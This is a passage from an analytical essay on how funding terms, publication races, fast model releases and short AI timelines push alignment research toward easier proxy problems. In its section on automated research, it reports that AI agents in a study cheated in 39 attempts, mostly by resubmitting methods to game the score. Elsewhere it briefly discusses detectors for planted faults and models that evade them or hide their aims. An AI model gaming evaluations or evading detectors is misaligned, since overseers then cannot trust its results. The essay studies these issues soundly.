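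People who leave academia early are harder to study. A student who quits after two years to join a safety organisation is not counted in the 5.7-year median time to a PhD and never enters a sample of tenured professors. Some may leave because a PhD would have kept them on small, publishable problems, and others because the new job offers better pay or more computing power. In the first case, safety organisations would be drawing the people most committed to target problems away from universities.

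Longer funding may not be enough for researchers who stay in academia, since there is evidence that longer grants encourage risk-taking only among scientists who already have tenure.

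## Grant length, milestones and the willingness to take risks

That evidence comes from a survey of US professors in Myers and Tham's *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023). They wanted to test a belief many funders hold, that scientists with more time take more risks. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that funds biomedical research, gave this as its reason for extending its awards from five years to seven. The belief draws on an economic theory about when to tolerate failure and on a study of HHMI's own scientists.

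### When to tolerate failure

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, modelled a worker who has two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. The worker can use a conventional method, which succeeds with a known probability *p*, or try a new one. The new method looks worse at first, with an expected probability of success *e*. If it succeeds once, though, the worker's estimate rises to *q*, which is higher than *p*. Someone who wants as many successes as possible should try the new method first if

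*e* ≥ *p* / (1 + *q* − *p*)

Suppose the conventional method works half the time, and one success with the new method would raise its estimated chance of working to 80%. The new method is then worth trying if its estimated chance beforehand is at least 38%. The worker accepts worse odds in the first period to get information they can use in the second.

With more periods, the information is useful for longer, so it is worth trying a method with a lower chance of success. The table extends the example to a worker who tries the new method once, keeps it if it works and otherwise goes back to the conventional one. In the last column, a failure in the first period ends the funding, whichever method the worker used.

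| Periods of funding | Lowest chance worth trying if the funder tolerates a first failure | Lowest chance worth trying if a first failure ends the funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 42% |
| 5 | 23% | 36% |
| 10 | 14% | 34% |

Longer funding makes much riskier attempts worthwhile if the funder tolerates a first failure. Otherwise it makes little difference, because someone who tries a new method will probably lose the funding before the later periods. With these invented numbers, two periods of funding with tolerance for a first failure encourage nearly as much risk as ten periods with a strict early review.

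Funders also need to keep workers from doing very little. Rewarding early success would help, but it would also steer workers away from the new method, because the conventional one is the most reliable way to succeed early. Manso concludes that a funder who wants exploration should tolerate early failure, or even reward it, and pay well for later success. This still discourages idleness because a worker who does nothing in the first period learns nothing and has little chance of the later reward. Under the best contract, someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

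The funder also has to commit to this in advance, since cutting off the money may look sensible after a bad first period. The worker needs prompt feedback to avoid wasting time on a failing method. Manso does not rule out cutting people off, because the threat discourages idleness as well as exploration, and either effect can be larger.

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory in a laboratory, where participants ran an imaginary lemonade stand. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, participants whose contract tolerated early failure and rewarded later success chose the best location 80% of the time, compared with 60% for those on a fixed wage and 40% for those paid by performance. But the lemonade stand had a best location that participants could find within the experiment, and nobody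 knows whether a good approach to hidden aims in AI systems exists.

### HHMI's scientists and the prize winners

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH gave him the grant but advised him to drop that project. He put nearly all his effort into it, won a renewal in 1984 and shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he had not had strong data in time.

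We hear this story because the gamble worked. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) uses it to introduce a more systematic test, which followed 73 life scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Most had five-year terms, while assistant professors had three years and full professors seven. They could change projects freely. To apply for renewal, they submitted their five most notable papers and a short plan, then defended their work before a panel of eminent outsiders. If HHMI did not renew them, they kept some funding for two more years. NIH's standard grant, the R01, typically lasted three to five years, paid for a project described in advance, and stopped if NIH did not renew it.

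HHMI scientists told Azoulay and colleagues that the first review was fairly lax, and the records support this. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remaining ones at the second, so about six in ten scientists would get through both. A scientist's publications helped predict the second decision but not the first. This pattern is close to what Manso recommends.

HHMI chooses people who are already very successful, so ordinary NIH grantees would make a poor comparison. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared the HHMI scientists with 393 winners of early-career prizes, which paid too little to run a laboratory, so most winners still needed NIH grants. (MIT News reported in 2009 that an early version of the study also used 92 holders of MERIT awards, which NIH gives to highly promising projects.) They excluded people with no reasonable counterpart in the other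 group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists in earlier papers, funding and field, and compared how much each group's output changed after HHMI made its appointments.

| Papers published | Extra output of HHMI scientists, weighted comparison | Extra output, unweighted comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 39% | 19% |
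| Among the 25% most cited | 31% | 24% |
| Among the 5% most cited | 55% | 34% |
| Among the 1% most cited | 97% | 44% |

Azoulay and colleagues prefer the weighted figures because the two groups were not equally successful to begin with. The estimates are imprecise because the study included so few scientists. The standard error for the 97% estimate implies a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to more than 200%.

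For about three years after the appointments, the two groups had similar output, with the prize winners slightly ahead in highly cited papers. The HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder reviewing the programme after three years would have found no benefit. The delay also fits the theory, which predicts slower returns from exploration, though the prize winners' early lead is too small to distinguish from chance.

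The HHMI scientists also changed direction more than the prize winners. Their papers' subject keywords overlapped about 10% less with those of their earlier work, and a wider range of journals cited their papers. They applied for NIH grants less often and got worse scores from NIH's reviewers when they did. Azoulay and colleagues think NIH's reviewers may be hostile to exploration, but they acknowledge that scientists with HHMI money may have put less effort into their NIH applications.

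### Doubts about the comparison

Before their appointments, the HHMI scientists had on average 8.5 papers among the 1% most cited, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Weighting can correct only for differences that appear in the data, and HHMI's judges knew much more than that. Nintil, a blog on how science works, compares the problem to picking fund managers by their past returns. Some managers with excellent records are skilled and others were lucky, and the lucky ones do worse later. If HHMI's judges could tell skill from luck, the scientists they chose would later do better than the prize winners even if the award changed nothing. The prize winners' output of highly cited papers did fall after the starting date, as this explanation predicts.

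Azoulay and colleagues answer that talent does not easily explain why HHMI scientists also failed more often. They counted a paper as a flop if it did worse than anything the scientist had published before the award, allowing for its age, and HHMI scientists had about 35% more flops. But they also published more papers. With the same weighting methods for both figures, total output was about 26% higher and flops were 31% to 37% higher, so the proportion of flops hardly rose. The higher flop count is therefore weak evidence that HHMI scientists took more risks. The change in their subjects is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on how many papers they wrote.

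Nintil also dismisses one result about novelty, that HHMI scientists used newer keywords, because it takes the effect to be only 0.027 years. This seems to be a misreading, since the figure comes from a model of proportional changes. The effect is therefore about 3%, or seven months for keywords that were on average 23 years old, which is still small.

HHMI also gave its scientists larger budgets, which may explain some of the extra papers, since they did not publish more per dollar than NIH's scientists. Prestige seems to matter less, because earlier research by Azoulay and others found that an HHMI award only slightly raised citations to a scientist's existing papers. Better students may also have joined HHMI laboratories, which trained about five times as many future prize winners per scientist. Even if the award caused every extra paper, the study can't show how much the longer term contributed,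 since HHMI also offered freedom, money, expert feedback and a soft landing.

NIH's Director's Pioneer Award pays selected scientists for five years without requiring a detailed project. Nintil reviewed an evaluation of 35 early winners that used expert judgements of papers as well as citations. The winners did about as well as HHMI scientists and better than unsuccessful finalists, but the finalists had somewhat weaker records to begin with. For the same money, NIH could have got more citations in total by funding ordinary grants.

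An earlier evaluation found that seven of 21 Pioneers had changed their plans after getting the award. Of the applicants who did not get it, 80% pursued at least part of their idea anyway, and 24% pursued all of it. A funder who pays for a risky project may therefore be paying for work that would mostly have happened without the grant, although perhaps more slowly.

### Offering professors imaginary grants

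Myers and Tham assigned hypothetical grants at random to avoid selection bias in who wins awards. Between October 2022 and March 2023 they emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 US institutions and received 4,175 usable replies. Each professor considered a grant of $100,000 to $2 million lasting two to ten years, then chose the two most important changes it would allow from five options: taking on riskier projects, working faster, moving away from current work, enlarging ongoing projects, or making results more accurate.

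With longer grants, professors were less likely to choose to work faster. On average, grant length had no clear effect on whether they chose riskier projects, which 53% of professors selected, but the effect differed by tenure. Extending a grant from five years to seven would move tenured professors about three percentage points further towards risk than untenured ones. Myers and Tham suggest that a somewhat longer grant is irrelevant to professors without tenure because of the timescale on which they are evaluated.

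Unexpectedly, professors who received larger grants were more likely to expand existing projects and less likely to start new ones. Myers and Tham think this may be because new projects need scarce inputs, such as a suitable postdoc, which limits how much money they can use. Neither the size nor the length of a grant affected how many professors chose accuracy.

All of these effects were small. Myers and Tham estimated that the differences found between real grants, such as 15% to 30% more time or money, would change the share of professors choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

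In a second experiment, each professor saw a grant of two to five years and was asked how much a grant of six to ten years would have to pay to be equally attractive. Myers and Tham assumed that the value of a grant with amount *A* and duration *D* is proportional to

*A*^γ × *D*^(1 − γ)

γ runs from 0, where only time matters, to 1, where only money matters. The answers gave a γ of about 0.77, and the average professor would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year. A professor who has or expects other grants can use them to continue a project when one grant ends, so a longer grant isn't worth much to them.

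Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably matters more by changing who applies than by changing what the winners do. This is plausible, but they found only that preferences differ and did not observe anyone applying. The fifth of professors who valued time the most would pay about $71,000 for another year, and the fifth who valued it the least about $44,000. Time should matter more to people whose research is cheap, who find it hard to raise money, or who are more averse to risk, and the survey answers broadly fit these predictions. So a funder who offers smaller, longer grants to encourage risk-taking might attract unusually cautious applicants.

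Only 3.3% of those contacted completed the survey, although respondents had similar publication and grant records to non-respondents, and Myers and Tham adjusted for differences in willingness to reply. The grants were also imaginary, so respondents had nothing to lose by saying they would take risks and may well have overstated their willingness to do so.

### How both studies can be right

In their survey, Myers and Tham varied the length of one grant and kept everything else fixed. An HHMI appointment changed several things at once, and scientists could expect it to last well beyond the first term. If the HHMI scientists' extra papers came mainly from freedom, money or the lax first review, a survey about length would not measure that effect. Length alone might also do little because its benefit depends on how a funder treats early failure, as the table of invented numbers shows. A professor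 offered a longer grant in the survey would still have to satisfy the same tenure committee and other funders.

The scientists in the HHMI study resemble those who responded to grant length in the survey. A typical scientist was close to a tenure decision when HHMI appointed them, and had a record that made tenure very likely. Myers and Tham think this is why their result agrees with the study, and that their result helps to show where the study's findings apply. A less secure scientist might not have taken the same risks with the same award.

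If Nintil is right about selection, the findings conflict even less. HHMI may be good at finding scientists who were about to do something new, so the award itself may have changed them only modestly. The survey results make this more believable, because shifts of one or two percentage points in strategy could hardly double anyone's output of highly cited papers.

Adding a year to an ordinary alignment grant is therefore unlikely to change much. The HHMI study gives some reason to expect more from a package that also lets people fail early and change direction, but only for those who were already good researchers. Neither study measured how hard the problems were. In the HHMI study, a geneticist who switches from yeast to mice counts as exploring, and so would an alignment researcher who moved the same detector from chemistry to history.

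### What alignment grants ask for

In its first round, the UK AI Security Institute awarded over £27 million to more than 60 alignment projects, or about £450,000 each on average. Grants were normally limited to £1 million, and the institute recommended that projects last four to six months. The typical grant at the universities in Myers and Tham's survey was much smaller, at $300,000, but lasted three years. Few projects could spend £450,000 in six months without a large team or a lot of computing, so some of the institute's projects probably run longer.

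The table compares the terms that matter for exploration at the institute, at HHMI in the 1990s, and under the NIH grants in the same study.

| Condition | HHMI appointment | NIH R01 grant | UK AISI alignment grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before renewal | Usually five years | Three to five years | Four to six months recommended, longer case by case |
| What the applicant promises | To do good research in their field | A particular project with defined deliverables | A particular project with clear, tangible outputs |
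| Early failure | Lax first review and two years of reduced funding | Money stops if NIH does not renew | Monthly payments depend on milestone reports |
| Feedback | Expert panel and annual scientific meetings | Written critiques of applications, of mixed quality | Support from alignment experts in some packages |

UK AISI does best on feedback. Besides money, it can offer grantees computing credits and help from researchers in its network, which is probably very useful to a mathematician or physicist new to alignment. Overall, its grants are closer to NIH's than to HHMI's, and far shorter than either. The institute wants ambitious proposals, but applicants have to describe their projects as a series of achievable steps.

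The timing of funding rounds can also favour predictable projects. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, the first round opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants on 20 February 2026, more than five months after the deadline. Grantees may have heard sooner, but that gap is about as long as the recommended project. According to *Our priority research areas*, the institute expected to reopen applications in summer 2026. If a second round took as long as the first, someone with a six-month grant from February 2026 would finish in August and wait until early 2027 for new money. They would have to apply again before they had many results, so it would be safer to propose a project with a predictable outcome.

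Even the two years that Coefficient Giving allowed in its call on high-stakes decisions are short compared with the four or five years that HHMI's scientists took to pull ahead. AI researchers may need less time, since an experiment on a small model can finish overnight while a geneticist has to wait for mice to breed. But faster experiments help less when the slow part is thinking of an experiment worth running.

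### Milestones that allow a change of plan

Suppose a researcher wins a six-month grant to improve the Tuesday detector, with three milestones: a working detector by month two, a comparison with four rivals by month four, and a paper by month six. In month two the researcher finds that a model trained to evade the detector succeeds in a way nobody expected. Understanding this would be more useful than the comparison, but it isn't one of the milestones. The researcher can ask the funder to change them, or finish the comparison first and hope to have time left. Capecchi, by contrast, had about four years when he could ignore his funder's advice, and no monthly payments depended on the projects he neglected.

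Milestones could also be written so that the same discovery satisfies them. Instead of promising a detector that catches 80% of faults, the researcher could promise to test it against evasive models and report what defeats it. The funder would still learn whether the researcher was working and could offer advice, which Manso thinks essential for exploration. A bad result would no longer threaten the next payment. However, the funder's staff would have more work, because they would have to judge whether a report of failure contains anything useful, and a researcher who had done very little could also report that nothing worked.

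There is also a serious case for cutting projects off early. Nintil describes a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015) in which the best way to get breakthroughs is to fund many projects and quickly drop those that show no promise. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) also favours paying grants in stages, to make sure researchers use the money productively. Nintil objects that scientists propose projects with the funder's rules in mind. If they expect a funder to drop anything that looks unpromising after a few months, they won't propose projects that take years to look promising, and the funder will never see the projects it discouraged. Staged funding also requires early results to predict later ones. In alignment, success on a planted fault may not predict later success, so staged funding could select the wrong projects.

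### Grants as job security

It is unclear whether the finding about tenure applies to alignment researchers at nonprofits, because Myers and Tham surveyed only professors. Longer grants might encourage more risk among these researchers than among untenured professors, even though neither group has tenure. An untenured professor with a seven-year grant still faces a tenure committee in year six, whereas for an independent researcher the grant may be the only source of income. A five-year grant would then be the closest thing to job security they could have.

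Researchers like Wentworth's Alice, who need little computing and find it hard to show results, should be among those who most value having more time. A smaller but longer grant might suit them, and it might attract applicants who would never propose a six-month project. A funder could test this cheaply by letting successful applicants choose between, say, £200,000 over one year and £160,000 over three, then comparing the projects they propose. It would have to assign some applicants their terms by lottery, because otherwise it would learn only which applicants prefer which terms.

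Longer grants also mean waiting longer for results. A five-year grant awarded in autumn 2026 would run until 2031, and a funder who expects highly capable AI systems before then has a strong reason to prefer a detector that will be ready in six months.

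## Racing to publish, fast model releases and the belief that little time remains

Researchers also hurry when nobody has set them a deadline. They might fear that another team will publish the same idea first, that the next AI model will make their results look outdated, or that highly capable AI will arrive before slow research can help anyone. Economists have closely studied the fear of being beaten to publication, but in biology rather than computer science.

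### The fear of being beaten

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model two scientists who work on the same idea in secret. Each decides how much to invest in getting the project started, and then how long to work on it before publishing. More time improves the work, by less and less, but it also gives the rival a chance to publish first. The expected reward for working for time *m* is

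*P* × *Q*(*m*) × e^(−*rm*) × [π*a* + (1 − π)*b*]

Here *P* is the project's potential, *Q*(*m*) is the fraction of it that the scientist achieves, and e^(−*rm*) discounts later rewards. π is the chance of publishing first, which earns credit *a*, while publishing second earns a smaller credit *b*.

A project's potential, *P*, multiplies everything else in the payoff, so it gives a scientist no direct reason to hurry. But both scientists invest more in a promising project, so each is more likely to face a race, and both publish sooner than they would without a rival. In the model, the most promising projects are therefore the most poorly executed.

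Hill and Stein tested this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The Protein Data Bank, a public database, holds nearly all of these structures, with objective measures of their quality, such as how well the proposed shape fits the experimental data. For 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein, Hill and Stein estimated the project's potential by predicting its citations from facts the protein researchers could have known beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein.

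They then compared high-potential projects (at the 90th percentile of potential) with low-potential ones (at the 10th). About 10% of the high-potential projects ended in a race, compared with 6% of the low-potential ones. Teams finished the high-potential projects more than two months sooner, and the quality of those projects was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins are just harder to work with. Controlling for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, shrank the gap in quality by only about 10%. They also studied structural genomics groups, publicly funded consortia that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. These groups have less to gain from being first. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but much less steeply, and they spent slightly longer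 on high-potential proteins. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two kinds of researcher, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition.

Competition itself seems to cause most of the quality gap. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the gap shrank by only about a quarter, so careless scientists choosing popular proteins can't explain all of it. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant in this comparison, though the database records only part of the time a team spends on a protein.

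Hill and Stein found similar evidence in a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told a randomly chosen group that another team was almost certainly working on it. That group expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for people who were told that they probably had no rival. They also planned about 3% fewer quality checks. Researchers in other fields, from ecology to social psychology, mostly gave similar answers, but the survey did not include computer science.

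### What coming second costs

A companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), measured what a team loses when a rival publishes first. In 1,611 races where both teams had finished the same structure before either result was public, the losing team's paper received 21% fewer citations, mostly because it appeared in a less prestigious journal. The losing papers still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations.

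Structural biologists surveyed about being scooped greatly overestimated both the harm and the risk. On average, the 822 respondents predicted that a scooped paper would get 59% fewer citations, and that they had a 27% chance of being beaten between submitting a paper and publishing it. In the data, that chance was about 3%.

These beliefs could cause haste by themselves. Suppose a team knows that it has a rival. It can publish now, having achieved 70% of the project's potential, with an 80% chance of being first. Or it can work for another six months and reach 90%, with a 30% chance of being first. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the cost of waiting for the reward.)

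| Penalty for coming second | Expected reward for publishing now | Expected reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 21%, as measured | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 59%, as scientists expect | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The team should wait if the penalty is as measured, but publish now if it is as expected. The better choice changes at a penalty of about 41%.

Newcomers have more reason to worry than established scientists. After losing a race, novices received 34% fewer citations to their later work, compared with 16% fewer for veterans. Little-known laboratories also gained less from winning. They received 46% of the two papers' combined citations when they beat a well-known laboratory, while a well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65%. A fellow who thinks a large AI company is building a similar detector may be right to feel at a disadvantage, whoever finishes first.

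### Which problems have races

Hill and Stein measured how hastily people work on a given problem. The structural biologists they studied did not switch to easier proteins to avoid losing a race, and they put slightly more people on promising projects. But the study judged promise by expected citations, and scientists could attempt all of these proteins with the same technique. The alignment problems at issue here are important but lack an agreed method, so the study doesn't show whether competition drives people away from them.

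Hill and Stein say their results should apply to a field if researchers agree in advance on which projects are promising, if they lose a lot by publishing second, and if quality comes from steady effort instead of occasional breakthroughs. Detecting planted faults meets these conditions fairly well. Many teams can see that a better detector would make a good paper, and an extra month of work makes the paper more reliable. Finding hidden aims in a highly capable model fits them poorly, because an extra six months might bring a new idea or nothing at all, and few people are close enough to an answer to race for it.

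If so, racing mainly damages work on proxy problems. It may still push that work further from the target problem, because a fellow in a hurry drops checks, and some of those checks restore difficulties that the proxy leaves out. For example, a fellow might skip the check in which a colleague plants a fault and keeps it secret, because it takes two weeks. The paper then stays on the same subject but answers an easier question.

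Competition could also have the opposite effect, because a researcher who doesn't want to race ten other teams to build a detector can choose a problem that nobody else is attempting. But a long project on a popular subject gives rivals years to publish part of it first. Researchers can protect themselves by publishing the first small piece early, which is another reason to divide work into least publishable units.

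The damage from haste is also easier to repair in some fields than in others. In structural biology, later teams recovered about 75% of the quality lost to racing, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment, and the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. Repeating the detector experiments on a small model might take a weekend. A hasty test that other researchers already use is harder to fix, because they want to compare new results with old ones.

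### New models and fast publication

Structural biologists keep their work secret until a journal accepts it, and 80% of those in Hill and Stein's survey rarely or never share drafts before then. Machine learning researchers usually post their papers on a preprint server, a public website for papers that have not been peer reviewed. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they do this partly to avoid slow publishers and partly to reduce the risk of another group publishing first.

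New AI models give them another reason. Suppose the fellow shows in May that the detector catches 80% of faults in a current model and presents the paper at a conference in December. If developers have released a more capable model by then, the audience will want to know whether the detector works on it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and compared three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere.

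A measurement of how often one model lies loses much of its value when people stop using that model. A detector may stay useful longer if its author shows that it works on several models, and a proof that certain detectors must miss some evasive models doesn't depend on which models developers have released. Frequent releases are therefore a good reason to do more general work, but they reward people who can quickly repeat an experiment on the newest model. Redoing the fellow's table for a new model takes days, while redoing the evasion experiments may take months because the model might evade the detector in a new way.

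Model releases also affect who feels able to take part in research. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers think they must join a company to work on the most advanced models, and that work without such access can feel less relevant. A student who feels this way could choose a theoretical problem that needs no access, or leave the university.

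Many safety researchers go beyond preprints and publish first on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where readers may reply within days, often in detail. Adam Gleave, who founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. Speed is only part of the explanation. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding machine learning conferences. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

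A forum suits some work on target problems better than a conference does. Alice could post her account of why the obvious approaches to eliciting latent knowledge fail, even though it has no benchmark, proof or recommendation. She would not have to wait for a deadline, and the few people who know the subject well might reply.

Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that this speed can lead a small community with shared friends and funders to gather around a few ideas and give them too little scrutiny. Some researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore earlier work and reinvent its methods. If the community comes to treat planted faults as a good stand-in for hidden aims, people on a forum where most members agree are unlikely to correct the mistake. An outside reviewer might ask what the Tuesday fault has to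 do with an aim, but might also ask for more results.

### The argument from short timelines

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect AGI within two years may avoid writing papers because they feel they have no time and must act at once. He was not necessarily giving his own view. His centre works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, which is not an obvious choice for someone who expects AGI that soon.

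The same reasoning can apply to the choice of problem. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Highly capable AI will probably arrive within a few years.
2. Safety research helps only if it is ready by then.
3. Work on target problems will usually take longer than that, while work on tractable proxy problems will not.
4. Results on the proxy problems will help with the systems that arrive.

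If all four are true, researchers should choose tractable problems, and working on the Tuesday detector instead of hidden aims is a sensible use of time.

The first premise depends on forecasts, and those made in 2026 differ widely. As of July, the typical forecast on the website Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a median of 2050 among the experts surveyed, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Some of the difference comes from what counts as AGI, because the institute uses a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

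The table shows how much these dates matter by comparing a six-month project with a six-year one. It assumes that the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year. The last column shows how much more valuable a result from the long project would have to be than one from the short project to make up for the risk of finishing too late.

| Half the chance of arrival falls within | Chance that the six-month project is ready first | Chance that the six-year project is ready first | Value needed from the long project |
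|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years, as in Hilton's example | 84% | 13% | 6.7 times |
| 6 years, close to the Metaculus forecast | 94% | 50% | 1.9 times |
| 24 years, close to the expert median | 99% | 84% | 1.2 times |

Timing hardly matters with the expert median but matters a lot with two years. These factors apply in addition to any difference in the odds of success. The table also compares one short project with one long one, although a researcher could finish twelve short ones in six years.

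Because nobody knows which row is right, a field can reasonably fund both kinds of work. Individuals can also ask in which futures their project would be useful. Someone who begins a six-year project is preparing mainly for AGI taking longer than six years, which is about as likely as not according to the Metaculus forecast.

The second premise is too strong, because unfinished work can be useful. If two years of study showed that a whole class of detectors fails against evasive models, a developer could stop relying on them, even if nobody had found a replacement.

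The third premise compares the wrong lengths of time if a proxy is only a step toward the target problem. The Tuesday detector takes ten weeks, but restoring all five difficulties might take years, and the first step may be of little use without the others. If the detector would not be useful on its own, expecting AGI in two years is a reason to skip it and try the target problem directly, however poor the odds.

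Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Some target problems may have no useful proxy, because making them tractable means removing the difficulty that matters. In the warehouse example, an AI system can control what its owner sees. A version in which the owner can always check the warehouse is much easier to study, but it removes the problem of tampering. Getting a result early doesn't help if it doesn't carry over to the target problem.

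Optimizing for a proxy might even do harm. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that a realistic intervention can advance alignment in one sense of the word and be counterproductive in another. They ask researchers to distinguish alignment as an ideal from the "alignment proxies" used in experiments. For example, training a model until it passes every honesty test might make it more honest, or only better at passing tests. A developer in a hurry would be more tempted to assume that the model had become more honest.

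The argument from short timelines is also convenient for people who wanted an easier problem anyway. One way to tell is whether they reconsider their choice when their forecasts change. Someone who chose a proxy because they thought time was short should reconsider if they come to expect AGI ten years later, but Carol, who turned away from the tampered sensors within seconds, probably would not.

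### Automated work on measurable problems

Carol's other justification was that near-term AI systems would help with the hard problems later. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how much AI can already do when the problem is easy to measure. Chen worked on the study as an Anthropic fellow, and the automated researchers ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

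The researchers chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that have public benchmarks, including flattery, leaking private information and deception. For each one, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method, and spend about 30 minutes training a small model with it. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks and rejected methods that clearly damaged its general ability. The agents never saw the test questions, and another AI checked their code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data.

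The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not been told about, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations of one to five turns designed to provoke misbehaviour, the retrained models did better in almost every case. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains did not carry over to other tests.

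The study also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is quite unfair to the humans. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and that the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

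They estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the computing for training, and paid their human participants $150 an hour. Through monitoring, they detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but more determined cheating might be harder to detect.

In this study, "deception" means that a model under pressure states something it privately knows to be false. A model that hid its aims might never do this on a test. Chen and colleagues say their results may not apply to open-ended research such as eliciting latent knowledge, where nobody can reliably score an answer. They also cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated research on such problems could be dangerous because people might not notice its mistakes. Agents also have nothing to work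 towards when a failure has no benchmark, for instance because nobody has discovered it. They might still make progress on failures that appear only after days of activity, but more slowly, because each test takes so long.

Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find. This would move people away from projects like the fellow's table of fifteen entries. In the invented cohort of 1,000 researchers, a ten-week project had an 80% chance of a result on the proxy problem and a 5% chance on the target, a ratio of sixteen to one. If agents would have found three-quarters of the proxy results anyway, a researcher on the proxy problem would add something new only 20% of the time, and the ratio would fall to four to one.

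This strengthens the case for working on unmeasured problems, especially for people who expect AI to advance quickly, since they should also expect agents to take over the measurable work soon. It undermines the argument that short timelines are a reason for humans to do measurable work.

People should move only so far, however. Someone who can see no way to begin on hidden aims won't find one because agents have taken over the work on detectors. Beginners also learn by doing small projects, and people will need to understand detectors to judge what the agents produce. A more modest move is to build tests for failures that don't yet have any, such as a set of evasive models with faults unknown to the testers. This is easier than solving the target problem, and it would give agents something better to work on. But the test is still a proxy, and agents would optimise for it while neglecting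 whatever difficulties it left out.

Fellowship reviews also still reward work that AI agents have made easy. A fellow who needs a poster by week ten can have an agent produce a comparison table overnight. The table adds less to the field than it used to, but unless the judges take that into account, it counts just as much towards an extension.

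## Has AI safety research drifted toward easier problems, and are deadlines the cause?

Deadlines, short fellowships and career clocks give individual researchers reasons to choose measurable problems, but we can't infer from this what the whole field has done. Critics tend to claim that safety research has moved toward tractable problems, that the move does harm, and that these time pressures caused it. Any of these claims could be false. The field might always have worked mostly on tractable problems. If it did move toward them, it might have done so for good reasons or because of what AI companies wanted.

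### Counting the work

The most thorough count is the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), the third in an annual series by the research consultancy Arb Research. Its team sorted a year of papers and forum posts, up to the end of November 2025, into research agendas, meaning groups of work with similar methods or aims. Outside its section on individual companies, the review lists 772 outputs under 74 agendas, though some outputs may appear under more than one agenda.

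The team did not code how tractable each agenda is. The closest thing they recorded is its "target case", their best guess at how difficult a version of the alignment problem the agenda is meant for. They took the idea from the researcher Richard Ngo. In the worst case, AI systems commonly seek power, deceive their overseers without any practice, and hide messages in their outputs. The average case is much milder, and the pessimistic case lies in between.

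| Target case | Agendas | Outputs | Largest agendas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 25 | 327 (42%) | Attacking current models to find failures (57), splitting a model's internal activity into interpretable parts (44) |
| Pessimistic | 19 | 166 (22%) | Removing dangerous knowledge from models (18), broad misbehaviour after narrow training (17) |
| Worst | 18 | 175 (23%) | Reverse engineering a model's internal algorithms (33), getting safe work out of untrusted models (22) |
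| Not coded | 12 | 104 (13%) | Miscellaneous interpretability (19) |

The largest group of outputs is thus aimed at the mildest of the three cases. Only 65 outputs (8%) are theory, which includes most of the work that doesn't depend on today's models.

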